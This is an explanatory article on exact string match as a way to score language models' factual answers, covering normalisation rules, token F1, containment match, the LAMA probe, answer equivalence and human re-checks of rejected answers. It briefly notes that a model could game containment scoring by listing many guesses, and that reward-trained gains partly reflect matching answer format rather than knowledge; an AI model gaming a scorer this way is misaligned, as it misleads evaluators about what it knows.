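# Exact String Match as a Test of What Language Models Know, and How It Fails on Synonyms

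## How exact string match scores a model's factual knowledge

Exact string match, usually shortened to exact match or EM, is a rule for marking a language model's answers to factual questions. A program compares the model's reply with a reference answer stored with the question, and counts the reply as correct only if the two strings are identical after light cleaning. The rule took its present form in 2016, in research on reading comprehension. Since about 2019, researchers have also used it to estimate how much factual knowledge a model has learned from its training text.

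Exact string match can mark a correct answer wrong because the same answer can have many surface forms, or ways of writing it. "PSG" and "Paris Saint-Germain" name the same football club. If the reference answer is "Paris Saint-Germain" and the model replies "PSG", the reply scores zero, the same as a wrong answer such as "Real Madrid".

### Getting a fact out of a model

A language model is a neural network that has learned to predict missing or upcoming words from a very large body of text. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. These aren't organized as a table of facts, so an experimenter who wants to know whether the model has stored the capital of Australia must give it some text and infer the answer from its output. A knowledge probe is a test that does this for many single facts to estimate what a model has stored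 from training.

Some probes use the cloze format, in which the model fills a gap in a sentence such as "Dante was born in ___". Others ask a plain question. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named this second format "closed-book question answering", after exams that students must answer from memory. The model receives only the question, whereas in an open-book test it also receives a document containing the answer or can search for one. A right closed-book answer therefore has to come from the model's parameters or a lucky guess. Google's T5, the model they tested, needed further training on pairs of questions and answers to do this, but current models need only an instruction. For example, *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tells each model that it has no search, tools or source documents and must rely on what it already knows.

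The same fact can often be tested with a question, such as "Who developed the theory of relativity?", or with a cloze prompt, such as "The theory of relativity was developed by ___". A model can answer a question with a word, a sentence or a paragraph, and the scorer must handle all of them. A cloze prompt leaves little room for style. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) prefers cloze prompts because scores on question answering also reflect fluency and style.

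### The rule and its cleaning steps

The standard definition comes from Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, which introduced a set of over 100,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. Let $\hat{y}$ be the model's reply and let $A$ be the accepted set, meaning all the strings that the scorer will count as correct for this question. Let $N$ be the cleaning function, which researchers call normalisation. Then

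$$\mathrm{EM}(\hat{y}, A) = \max_{a \in A} \; \mathbf{1}\left[\,N(\hat{y}) = N(a)\,\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the two cleaned strings are identical and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the maximum over the accepted answers, so matching any one of them is enough. The test score is the average over all questions, usually given as a percentage.

The number of accepted answers varies a good deal. Each question in SQuAD's development and test sets has at least three answers from different people, though some may be identical. TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, includes lists of aliases, or other names for the same person, place or thing. Some papers, such as *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability* (2026), write the formula in its strictest form, with a single reference answer and no cleaning.

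The official SQuAD scoring script, which Hugging Face hosts, cleans the model's reply and the reference answer before comparing them. It lowercases the text, deletes punctuation, replaces the words "a", "an" and "the" with spaces, and then trims and collapses the spaces. The reply "The U.S. State Department." becomes "us state department". If the reference answer is "US State Department", it becomes the same string, and the script marks the reply correct. If the reference answer is "Department of State", it becomes "department of state", and the script marks the reply wrong.

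None of these steps involves meaning, and they have some odd effects. Deleting punctuation joins the text on either side, so "s-block" becomes "sblock" and doesn't match "s block". It also turns "3.5 million" into "35 million", so the script treats them as the same answer. "Vitamin A" loses its "A" because the script removes it as an article. Accents stay, so "Beyoncé" and "Beyonce" don't match.

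Researchers also clean answers in different ways before comparing them. The general exact-match function in Hugging Face's evaluation library checks case and punctuation by default, so it rejects "paris" for "Paris" unless the user switches off the case check. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps hyphens inside words and removes only leading articles. Other languages need their own rules. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) also strips Spanish and Arabic articles and splits Chinese and Japanese into characters. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a competition on everyday knowledge across cultures, reduces words to their stems in heavily inflected languages such as Arabic. Two teams can therefore report different "EM" scores for identical replies.

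### Token F1 and containment match

Exact match is all or nothing. Rajpurkar and colleagues paired it with a score that gives partial credit, token F1. It cleans both strings as before, splits them into words (the "tokens" of the name), ignores word order and measures the overlap:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{number of shared tokens}}{\text{tokens in reply} + \text{tokens in reference answer}}$$

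In F1, a word that occurs twice in both strings counts twice. As with exact match, the scorer keeps each question's highest score across the accepted answers, then averages over questions. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) gives an example where the two scores differ. A question asks in what century something happened, the reference answer is "10th century" and the model replies "10th". Exact match is 0. The reply's only token matches one of the two in the reference, so precision is 1, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 2/3.

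People lose marks under exact match too. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one person's answer to each SQuAD question against other people's answers, as if a model had produced it. The human answers scored 77.0 per cent on exact match and 86.8 on F1. Most mismatches came from an extra phrase, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" for "monsoon trough", rather than from real disagreement.

Containment match is another way to loosen the rule. It accepts a reply if an accepted string occurs anywhere inside it:

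$$\mathrm{CM}(\hat{y}, A) = \max_{a \in A} \; \mathbf{1}\left[\,N(a) \text{ occurs in } N(\hat{y})\,\right]$$

Checking whether the reply contains the reference answer suits chat models, which tend to answer in sentences. However, it can reject a correct reply that is shorter than the reference answer. If the reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris", the reply "Paris" fails because it does not contain the whole sentence. *Towards Query-Agnostic RAG Evaluation via Query Coverage and Claim Verifiability*, which uses this example, tests for containment in both directions and accepts the reply.

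The choice of matching rule can greatly change a model's score. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on closed-book TriviaQA questions. The model scored 36.5 per cent under exact match and 60.1 per cent under a form of containment match. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the two scores were 6.0 and 30.7 per cent.

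If a reply is scored as correct whenever it contains the accepted string, a model could list ten guesses and get the point if one of them is right. Ma and Hewitt guard against this by having a second language model, GPT-5-mini, pick out a single answer from the reply before they look for the accepted string. Plain substring matching can also find the accepted string inside a longer word, as when the accepted answer is "Oman" and the reply is "Romania".

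### What the scorer decides and what is true

A scorer of this kind marks each reply correct or incorrect, and the reply itself may be right or wrong under either mark, so there are four possible cases.

| | The reply is right | The reply is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Scorer accepts it** | True positive | False positive |
| **Scorer rejects it** | False negative | True negative |

"PSG" for "Paris Saint-Germain" is a false negative, a right answer marked wrong. "35 million" for "3.5 million" is a false positive, a wrong answer marked right. (The labels are not always steady in the literature. Roberts and colleagues use "false negatives" in this sense, but in one caption they call correctly rejected answers "true positives".)

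TP, FP and FN are the numbers of replies in the first three of these cases, and $n$ is the number of questions. The published score is $(TP + FP)/n$, while the share of questions the model got right is $(TP + FN)/n$. The published score is therefore lower than the true share by $(FN - FP)/n$. The scorer's sensitivity is the share of the model's right answers that the scorer accepts, $TP/(TP + FN)$. If a model gets 60 questions out of 100 right, and the scorer accepts 45 of those replies along with one wrong one, the published score is 46 per cent, which is 14 points too low, and the sensitivity is 75 per cent.

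As long as the reference answers are correct, exact match produces few false positives, because a wrong answer rarely matches a right one after cleaning. Almost all of its errors are false negatives, which are correct answers that it marks wrong. Containment match removes some false negatives but produces more false positives.

### The LAMA probe

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAMA (LAnguage Model Analysis), the first influential attempt to measure a language model's stored facts by exact string match. LAMA tested how well models could serve as a knowledge base, a database that holds facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). For each relation, the researchers wrote a sentence template by hand, for example "[S] was born in [O]". They put in the subject and left the object blank for the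 model to fill in, and they took a model to know the fact if it could do so correctly.

Most of LAMA's facts came from T-REx, a set of triples from the Wikidata database aligned with Wikipedia text. LAMA used 41 relations from T-REx, with at most 1,000 facts each and about 34,000 in all. It also included roughly 5,500 facts about people's birthplaces, birth dates and places of death, about 11,500 commonsense facts (such as "birds have feathers"), and 305 SQuAD questions that the team rewrote as fill-in-the-blank sentences.

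A model of this type assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) in its vocabulary, so the experimenter can rank the tokens by probability. LAMA used precision at k, or P@k, which for one fact is 1 if the correct object is among the k highest-ranked tokens and 0 otherwise. The team averaged these scores over the facts of each relation and then over relations. For P@1, the top token must be the correct one, so the measure amounts to exact match with a single accepted string and no cleaning.

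The models' vocabularies ranged from about 30,000 tokens for Google's BERT to about 800,000 for ELMo, an older model. A larger vocabulary contains more wrong tokens that could rank above the right answer. Petroni and colleagues therefore had every model rank only the roughly 21,000 tokens that all the vocabularies shared, counting upper-case and lower-case forms as different tokens.

Petroni and colleagues also restricted the test to objects one token long. Producing several tokens requires choosing how many candidates the search keeps open, how to correct for length, and how heavily to penalise repetition. Each choice affects the result, and they feared that these settings would obscure the knowledge they were trying to measure. Models like BERT, which read the text on both sides of a gap, were also poorly suited to writing several tokens, and making them do it well was still an open research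 problem. These reasons were sensible in 2019, but the restriction excluded most names of more than one word, along with two of the five relations in one source, because their objects were mostly too long.

Some facts have several true objects. For example, a country can border five others. When LAMA tested one of these objects, it removed the other known ones from the ranking so that they could not lower its rank. It did not do the same for synonyms. Each query had one correct string, and any other name for the same thing counted as a competing answer, so BERT-large lost a point for "Labour" where the key had "Labor".

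BERT-large, the best of the models on T-REx, reached a P@1 of 32.3 per cent. Always guessing the most common object for each relation gave 22.0 per cent. A conventional system that extracted facts from sentences known to contain them, with generous help in identifying the entities, gave 33.8 per cent. BERT-large scored 74.5 per cent on relations that pair one subject with one object, such as capitals, but only 24.3 per cent on those where both sides can have several partners. The correct object was among its top ten tokens about 60 per cent of the time. The model and its scores are now outdated, but the results persuaded many researchers that a language model holds facts that one can read out and count.

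*REAP* (2026) traces a series of later shared tasks that dropped LAMA's assumption of one object per relation and let a query have none, one or many. LAMA is still in use. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained on anonymised text to keep them from memorising facts, and uses LAMA to check that they have not. In one pair of models with 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy falls from 34.7 per cent with ordinary text to 3.9 per cent with anonymised text. The treatment of synonyms seems unlikely to explain a drop of that size.

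### Why the method spread, and who still uses it

Exact match suited SQuAD because every answer was a stretch of text that the system had to select from the passage. A system that found the right place would usually return the right characters. Rajpurkar and colleagues presented this format as a benefit because its answers are easier to evaluate than free-form ones. The textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates exact match's agreement with human judgement as "very high" for questions whose answers a system extracts from a text.

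Open-domain question answering, where no passage comes with the question, then borrowed the rule from reading comprehension. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) still described string matching as the field's de facto method in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*. Roberts and colleagues applied the rule to closed-book tests, including SQuAD's cleaning steps. They expected many false negatives, because exact match assumes that a system copies its answer from a source, whereas their model wrote its own. A closed-book test has no passage to settle the wording of the answer, as SQuAD did.

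*The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) attributes the wide use of word-matching scores to easy implementation and low computing requirements. The low computing requirements matter most when there are many replies to score. Lou and colleagues altered the internal activity of several models at many strengths and needed a score at every setting, so they searched the first 256 tokens of each reply for the candidate answers. They compared the results with those of a language model judge on 100 replies from each of four datasets. The overall proportions were close for most categories, though this does not guarantee agreement on each reply. String matching is also repeatable, since the same replies and answer key always give the same score, and it avoids the mistakes a judge model might make.

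*SemEval-2026 Task 7* also defends strict matching. It considered scoring by similarity of meaning but rejected it because a wrong answer can be close in meaning to the right one. If people somewhere typically have a croissant for breakfast, "bread" is close in meaning but still wrong. The paper accepts that exact match has limitations but judges it more reliable for questions of this kind. That seems right for the croissant example, but the argument only supports rejecting near misses and gives no reason to reject a true synonym.

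Exact match (EM) is still in use. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese family of models, lists EM as the metric for its closed-book knowledge tests. The larger model scores 85.6 per cent on TriviaQA, 55.2 on SimpleQA Verified, 62.6 on FACTS Parametric and 51.1 on MultiLoKo, a multilingual test. These are base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants, and each prompt opens with 5 or 25 worked examples. The examples show the model what an answer should look like, which presumably keeps its replies short. The report also lists EM for multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a letter and synonyms cannot arise.

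Smaller studies also use exact match. *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs* (2026) uses it to measure factual accuracy on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. *Profile-Then-Reason* (2026) uses it as the main measure to compare two ways of running an AI agent, and counts a match to any listed alias as correct. *SAGE-QA* (2026) applies it to current models from Google and Anthropic on reading comprehension, the task it was first used for. *Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) uses containment instead, accepting any reply that includes a listed alias. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (2026) also uses containment, because its systems write whole paragraphs and the strict rule would give nearly all of them zero. It still reports the score as "EM", so that label doesn't always mean the strict rule.

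Other recent work uses exact match only as a secondary check or not at all. *On the Tip of the Tongue* scores answers mainly with a language model and uses exact match and F1 as a deterministic check on the result. *Blind Men and the Elephant* has a language model grade the answers on meaning.

Exact match is also used as a training signal. Ma and Hewitt used reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, to improve GPT-OSS-20B's recall of facts. A reply received 1 point for an exact match, half a point if it only contained the reference answer and nothing otherwise, with a small deduction for bad formatting. After training on TriviaQA questions, the model's exact-match score on held-out questions rose by 27.1 percentage points, to 63.6 per cent. Its score on the looser measure rose by 9.9 percentage points, to 70.0 per cent. The model seems to have become better at recalling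 facts, but much of the exact-match gain seems to come from learning to write answers in the same form as the reference answers.

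## When two different strings are the same answer

Exact match checks whether two strings are identical, but an experimenter wants to know whether they are the same answer. Answer equivalence means that either of two answers would correctly answer the question asked. "PSG" and "Paris Saint-Germain" are equivalent for almost any question about football, but not for the question "What does PSG stand for?"

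### A definition that works in one direction

Bulian, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation*, gave a narrower definition that human raters could apply. They worked with SQuAD, so every question came with a Wikipedia passage. On their definition, a reply is a good answer in place of the reference answer if it meets two conditions, given the question and the passage:

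1. It contains at least the relevant information that the reference answer contains, and omits none of it.
2. It adds nothing misleading and no excessive superfluous detail.

Let $R_q(a)$ be the information in answer $a$ that is relevant to question $q$. For a reply $\hat{y}$ and a reference answer $r$, the condition on missing information is then

$$R_q(r) \subseteq R_q(\hat{y})$$

This makes the relation asymmetric. One SQuAD question asks why Warsaw's flora is so rich in species, and the reference answer is just "location". A reply that places Warsaw on the border of several big floral regions passes because it includes that information and adds more. If that reply were the reference answer, "location" would fail because it leaves out the useful part. Another question asks what is typical of Southern California's weather apart from many sunny days. The reference answer is "infrequent rain",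 and the reply "rain" fails because it omits the essential word "infrequent".

To score a reply, a marker only has to decide whether it can stand in for the reference answer. The reverse need not hold, so this is not an equivalence relation in the mathematical sense. A reply that improves on the reference deserves full credit. Exact match and token F1 can't distinguish the two directions, because swapping the two strings doesn't change either score.

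Bulian and colleagues kept the word "equivalent" out of their instructions to raters because people might interpret it differently. An early version asked whether the second answer could replace the first, which often confused raters. The final version first asked whether the second answer was completely different from the first. If it wasn't, the rater decided whether it would give someone asking the question at least the same information, without important omissions or misleading additions. A pair counted as equivalent if the rater answered no to the first question and yes to the second. Raters judged 55 per cent of the non-matching pairs equivalent, and two randomly chosen ratings of the same pair agreed 92 per cent of the time.

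The definition has to include the question because the question determines which information is relevant. When the question is which types of teachers are retiring the most, "secondary school" is as good an answer as "secondary school teachers". If the question were about schools, the two would be different answers. The passage can matter too, but less often. One question asks who Nikola Tesla thought would run the world of the future, and "Queen Bees" matches the reference answer "women" only because the passage uses it as a metaphor. In a random sample of 100 examples, Bulian and colleagues found that only 2 or 3 per cent needed a close look at the passage, which is convenient for closed-book tests because they have no passage. The date of asking can also matter. "February 2022" and "4 months ago" are equivalent answers to "When were the last Olympics?" only in June 2022.

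This definition compares a reply with the reference answer and not with the facts. If the reference answer is wrong, a reply equivalent to it is wrong as well. If a question has several right answers, a reply can be right without being equivalent, in this narrower sense, to the one in the key. Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026), in *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, allow for the second problem by sorting replies into eight classes:

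- **Exact:** the reply repeats the reference answer.
- **Equivalent:** it has the same meaning in other words.
- **Alternative-correct:** it is a different right answer, such as another three cities when the question is "Name three cities in Europe".
- **Overinclusive-valid:** it is right and adds accurate, relevant detail.
- **Partial:** it gives only some of what the question asked for, such as two cities.
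- **Overinclusive-invalid:** it contains the right answer along with a false or unsupported claim.
- **Invalid:** it is wrong in some way that the other classes don't cover.
- **Contradictory:** it contradicts the reference answer or the premise of the question.

The list runs from best to worst, with the first three classes about equal. Yotkova and colleagues acknowledge that some neighbouring classes, such as partial and overinclusive-valid, could rank differently in other applications. Exact match gives full marks to the first class and zero to the other seven, unless the accepted set contains the reply.

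### Synonyms, shared reference and similar text

Two words are synonyms only in particular senses. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter language model that had to list the words for one dictionary sense, roughly "a thing that serves as the basis for copies". The correct set was "archetype", "original" and "pilot". The model omitted "pilot" and added several near-synonyms that don't have this sense, including "prototype", "specimen" and "copy". Accepting near-synonyms without checking their sense would count wrong answers as correct. Answers can also be equivalent without being synonyms, as "secondary school" and "secondary school teachers" show.

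Shared reference, where two expressions pick out the same person, place or thing, doesn't guarantee equivalence either. "Beijing" and "Peking" refer to the same city, but "Beijing" doesn't answer the question "What was Beijing previously called?" Two answers can also refer to different things and both be right. Kamalloo and colleagues accept both "Camping World Stadium" and "Orlando, Florida" as answers to a question about where the Citrus Bowl, an American football game, is held.

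Textual similarity is the least reliable guide of the three. The reference answer to a question about the commonly believed relationship between NP and co-NP, two classes of computational problem, is "NP is not equal to co-NP". The reply "P is not equal to NP" is wrong, though it shares nearly all its words with the reference. The answers "0.5–1.4 m" and "50–140 cm" give the same rise in sea level but share no tokens, so their F1 is zero.

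The ranking of two replies can also depend on the similarity measure. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* (El Hamdani, Haffoudhi et al., 2025) discusses a question about who owns a Paris Metro station. The reference answer is "RATP (Regie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)", the transport operator's abbreviated and full names. The paper reports that the wrong answer "Paris" is closer to this reference in string similarity than the right answer "RATP Group", presumably because "Paris" occurs inside "Parisiens". Token F1 would rank "RATP Group" higher, since it shares a whole word with the reference and "Paris" shares none.

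### The kinds of mismatch

Right answers fail to match for many reasons besides synonyms. The examples below come from Bulian and colleagues, Kamalloo and colleagues, *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021), and two papers on reasoning, *PoTRE* (2026) and *CogniLoad* (2025).

| Kind of mismatch | Example |
|---|---|
| Synonym | "a virtual reality simulator" and "a virtual reality world" |
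| Alias | "Timothy Donald Cook" and "Tim Cook" |
| Abbreviation | "science fiction" and "sci-fi" |
| Spelling or inflection | "reaggea" and "reggae"; "Napoleon's" and "Napoleon" |
| Added or missing word | "ordinary citizens" and "citizens" |
| Right answer inside a sentence | "1995" and "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" |
| Number or unit | "1.4" and "7/5" |
| Coarser or finer detail | "1960" and "July 4, 1960" |
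| One item of a list | "the United States Postal Service", missing from the accepted examples of a government monopoly |
| Ambiguous question | "February 26, 2018" and "May 07, 2018", for the date of the next episode of a television series |
| Wrong reference answer | "K'iche" in the key, where the largest ethnic group in Mexico is "Mestizos" |

Some examples fit more than one row. "B. R. Ambedkar" is both an alias and an abbreviation of "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar". The synonym example, which comes from Kamalloo and colleagues, is loose. No dictionary lists "simulator" and "world" as synonyms, and the two phrases are interchangeable only as answers to that question. In the spelling example, the *CogniLoad* benchmark itself misspells "reggae" as "reaggea" in its answers, so its scorer has to accept the correct spelling as an alternative.

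Some list questions ask for any one example, as with the government monopoly, and a correct item deserves full marks even if it is missing from the key. Others ask for the whole list, such as El Hamdani and colleagues' question about which teams Lionel Messi has played for. The reference answer is Argentina, Inter Miami, Barcelona and Paris Saint-Germain. In their illustration, the model lists the three clubs correctly but gives Spain as the national team. Exact match on the whole string gives this answer zero. El Hamdani and colleagues instead score each team separately, regardless of order. Three of the four teams the model lists are right (a precision of 3/4), and three of the four reference teams appear in its answer (a recall of 3/4).

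### How common each kind is

Kamalloo and colleagues counted the kinds of mismatch among right answers. They collected the answers of 12 question-answering systems to 301 questions from NQ-Open, the open-domain version of Natural Questions. Two people judged each of the 1,490 distinct question-and-answer pairs, and a third settled disagreements. The judges didn't know which answers came from the key, so they could mark the key's answers wrong too. They accepted 493 answers that exact match had rejected.

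| Kind of mismatch | Share of the 493 right answers |
|---|---|
| Semantic equivalence: same meaning, different string | 50.3% |
| List questions | 20.6% |
| Coarser or finer detail | 15.0% |
| Data faults: ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers | about 14% |

These shares leave less than one per cent for a fifth category, numerical answers that agree exactly or approximately, such as "about 3.99 degrees" and "3.97 degrees".

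Semantic equivalence has six subtypes, which together cover 50.3 per cent of the 493 answers. The three most common are an added or missing word, such as "in the Gospel of Luke" for "Gospel of Luke" (11.4 per cent), a right answer inside an explanation (10.1 per cent), and different names for the same thing (9.3 per cent). The remaining 19.5 per cent is split between synonyms, more elaborate answers and punctuation differences. None of these can exceed 9.3 per cent, so synonyms make up at most 9.3 per cent, or about 46 answers. The other two can total at most 18.6 per cent, so synonyms make up at least 0.9 per cent.

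Synonyms in the strict sense therefore account for roughly 1% to 9% of the right answers that exact match rejected. Even when aliases and other alternative names are included, the share stays below 20%, so exact match rejected most of these answers for other reasons.

Simple changes to the string rule would fix much of the rest. Kamalloo and colleagues found that most of the mismatches were linguistically shallow, so a regular expression (a search pattern that allows for variations in the text) can catch them. Containment match accepts the sentence about Michael Jordan if the accepted answer is "1995". But no general pattern can match "Peking" to "Jicheng", or one synonym to another. Somebody has to list these equivalents in the answer key or use a grader that can already recognize them.

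The percentages depend on the questions and systems. Ten of the 12 systems looked up documents before they answered, and the two closed-book ones were versions of InstructGPT, a 2022 model. A chat model that answers in full sentences would produce more mismatches of the Michael Jordan type, while LAMA's one-token answers rule them out. An earlier, smaller analysis in *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* (2021) also found that differences in wording were the largest group. It examined 50 sample questions for which human raters had accepted an answer that didn't match the reference. Of the answers the raters called "definitely correct", 60 per cent had the same meaning as the reference, as with "about 930 BCE" and "around 930 BCE", compared with 22 per cent of those they called only "possibly correct".

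### Hard cases

Kamalloo and colleagues give the example of the question "what was the city of Beijing previously known as?" The accepted answer is "Peking", but "Jicheng", a much older name, is also right. The two are equivalent in the broad sense that either correctly answers the question. They are not equivalent under Bulian and colleagues' definition, because "Jicheng" doesn't convey that people once called the city Peking. This case falls into Yotkova and colleagues' alternative-correct class. The question needs no clarification, since it allows any former name. The answer key is incomplete, and a scorer that rejects "Jicheng" makes an error.

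A less clear case is El Hamdani and colleagues' question about what the Washington Square Arch in New York is made of. The reference answer is "Tuckahoe marble", and the model replies "marble". The reply is true, but whether it is enough depends on whether "Tuckahoe" is relevant, which a tourist and a stonemason might judge differently. "Marble" is also an easy guess for a monumental arch, so in a knowledge probe it is weaker evidence than "Tuckahoe marble" that the model has stored this fact.

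The same problem arises with dates. Asked when the fiftieth star joined the United States flag, a model might reply "1960" when the answer key has "July 4, 1960". Kamalloo and colleagues treat both as valid, which seems reasonable for a question that asks only "when". But this tolerance needs a limit. If "1960" can replace the full date, "the 1960s" can perhaps replace "1960", and "the twentieth century" can replace "the 1960s". Each step loses only a little precision, yet few people would accept the last answer in place of the first.

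If the reference answer is true, a less specific reply is also true, though it may say too little. A more specific reply can be false. *PoTRE* lists "Aspergillosis" as a correct reply that exact match rejected because the key had "Fungal infection". Aspergillosis is one of many fungal infections, so the key alone can't show that the model named the right one. Bulian and colleagues raise a related concern about models that write their own answers and may add false details, such as a middle name or a more precise date.

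Researchers have conflicting rules for how detailed an answer may be. *Return or Revise?* (2026) instructs the language model that grades the answers to accept aliases, abbreviations and date formats but to reject broader or narrower answers. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) allows extra detail as long as it doesn't change or contradict the answer. If the key has "1960" and the model replies "July 4, 1960", the second rule accepts the reply, while a strict reading of the first rejects it as too narrow. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026), which tests whether models can produce complete lists, accepts translations and spelling variants of each item and tells its grader to reject whenever it is unsure. Two tests with the same questions and replies could therefore report different scores without either grader making a mistake.

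Si and colleagues couldn't agree on whether a model had correctly answered "Who sang the song Tell Me Something Good?", and labelled the case debatable. The reference answer is "Rufus and Chaka Khan", and the model replied "Rufus". Chaka Khan was the band's vocalist, so the reply gives the act that recorded the song and includes her without naming her as the singer. Si and colleagues checked 150 answers that became correct when they added aliases to the answer keys of three datasets, and found only two debatable.

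In another example from Si and colleagues, an alias is a wrong answer. The question asks for Everton football club's semi-official nickname, and the reference answer is "the people's club". A database of aliases lists "Everton F. C." as an equivalent. That names the same club but isn't the nickname, so a scorer that accepted it would produce a false positive. Si and colleagues found this type of error relatively common in SQuAD. They suspect that question writers often worked from the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article, which tends to list a subject's other names, and so asked about those names.

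### Scorer errors and disputes about the question

One way to sort these cases is to consider whether a marker who knew all the relevant facts could mark the reply without asking what the questioner wanted. If so, rejecting a right answer is a scoring error. If not, the disagreement is about what the question means, and comparing answers cannot settle it.

Exact match makes a scoring error when it rejects a synonym, alias, abbreviation, alternative spelling, equal quantity or a sentence containing the right answer, unless the question is about the name, spelling or unit itself. It also makes an error when it rejects a correct list item that is missing from the key, such as "Jicheng". A wrong reference answer also leads to an error, but the fault is in the key. The program correctly finds that "Mestizos" and "K'iche" differ, and a scorer that understood meaning perfectly would find the same.

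Differences of detail are disputes unless the question states how precise the answer should be. Asking "in what year" or "on what date" would settle the flag question one way or the other. Incomplete lists are disputes when the question doesn't make clear whether every item is required. Ambiguous questions are disputes by definition, and even careful researchers can overlook them. Kamalloo and colleagues give "Jack Nicholson" as a wrong answer to the question of who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, on the grounds that he won in 1976. The ceremony was in 1976, but it honoured the films of 1975, and people date the awards both ways.

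By Kamalloo and colleagues' figures, half of the 493 rejected answers meant the same as the reference answer, so rejecting them was a scoring error. The same is true of many of the list answers. Differences in detail and ambiguous questions account for between 15 and about 29 per cent of the rejections, depending on how many of the data faults were ambiguities.

Kamalloo and colleagues' two judges disagreed on 202 of the 1,490 pairs, or 13.6 per cent, mostly over ambiguous questions, list questions and questions whose answers change with time. In the EfficientQA competition, raters agreed only 61.3 per cent of the time on whether a question was ambiguous, which was not far above chance. The 92 per cent agreement among Bulian and colleagues' raters came from an easier task, since they had a reference answer and a passage showing what the question was about. That level of agreement is a reasonable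 target for an automatic scorer on plain cases. On disputed cases, the score depends partly on how much detail researchers demand or which reading of the question they adopt, and they need to publish that decision with the score.

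## How often right answers are marked wrong, and whether rankings survive

Researchers measure how often exact match rejects right answers by having people or a second language model mark the same replies, then comparing the scores. The gap has ranged from a fraction of a percentage point to almost 59 points, mostly because models phrase their answers differently. The better of two models usually still ranks higher if both lose about the same share of their right answers, but the order can reverse if one writes sentences and the other writes bare names.

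### Human checks from 2020 to 2023

Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers from their T5 model that exact match had rejected on Natural Questions. Of these, 62 per cent were wrong. Another 13.3 per cent differed from the key only in phrasing, such as "Katherine Kiernan Maria Mulgrew" for the actress Kate Mulgrew, and a further 13.3 per cent were right answers missing from the key. The remaining 11.3 per cent belonged to questions that nobody could answer without knowing when they were asked or which article they referred to. After crediting the right answers and dropping the unanswerable questions, the team put the model's accuracy at 57.8 per cent, compared with an exact-match score in the mid-thirties.

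In the EfficientQA competition of the same year, three raters marked each answer from eight systems. *NeurIPS 2020 EfficientQA Competition* counts an answer as "definitely correct" if at least two of the three said so. The systems scored between 5.7 and 13.5 points higher on this measure than on exact match, even though each question had up to five reference answers. The system with the highest exact-match score went from 54.0 to 65.8 per cent on "definitely correct" answers, and to 78.1 per cent when "possibly correct" ones counted too. For that system, loosening the standard added about as many points as switching from exact match to human raters.

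Kamalloo and colleagues found much larger scoring errors for InstructGPT, the general-purpose language model behind their two closed-book entries. The zero-shot prompt contained only the question, and the few-shot prompt added 64 sample questions with answers. The judges were members of the team and could use a search engine. The team then added every answer the judges accepted to the answer key and rescored all the systems. The table shows seven of the 12 entries.

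| System | Exact match (%) | Human judges (%) | Gain (points) | Exact match ÷ human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6 | 71.4 | 58.8 | 0.18 |
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9 | 75.8 | 41.9 | 0.45 |
| DPR | 45.9 | 58.8 | 12.9 | 0.78 |
| Contriever & FiD | 46.5 | 66.5 | 20.0 | 0.70 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8 | 73.1 | 22.3 | 0.69 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8 | 71.4 | 18.6 | 0.74 |
| EMDR² | 53.2 | 73.1 | 19.9 | 0.73 |

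The last column estimates the scorer's sensitivity, assuming that exact match accepted no wrong answers. Sensitivity is between 0.69 and 0.78 for the ten systems that looked up documents, and is highest for DPR, which copies its answer out of a retrieved passage. The two InstructGPT runs, which used the same model with the same parameters, are far below that range. Their scores differ by 21.3 points under exact match but by only 4.4 under the judges, so most of the exact-match gap comes from how the model wrote its answers.

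A third check from this period is less reliable. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, marked the answers of five systems to about 3,000 Natural Questions items and 1,938 TriviaQA items. They used exact match for only one system, which combined DPR with FiD, a model that writes an answer from retrieved passages. Its score rose from 56.1 per cent under exact match to 68.4 per cent under their own marking on Natural Questions, and from 73.5 to 79.6 per cent on TriviaQA. The smaller gap on TriviaQA is to be expected, since its answer keys list aliases.

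Wang and colleagues used containment match for the chat models because the replies were long, but it still missed many right answers. GPT-3.5 scored 50.7 per cent on Natural Questions under containment and 65.1 per cent when people marked the answers. Bing Chat scored higher on TriviaQA under containment (81.6 per cent) than with human markers (73.1 per cent), which would mean that containment accepted many wrong answers.

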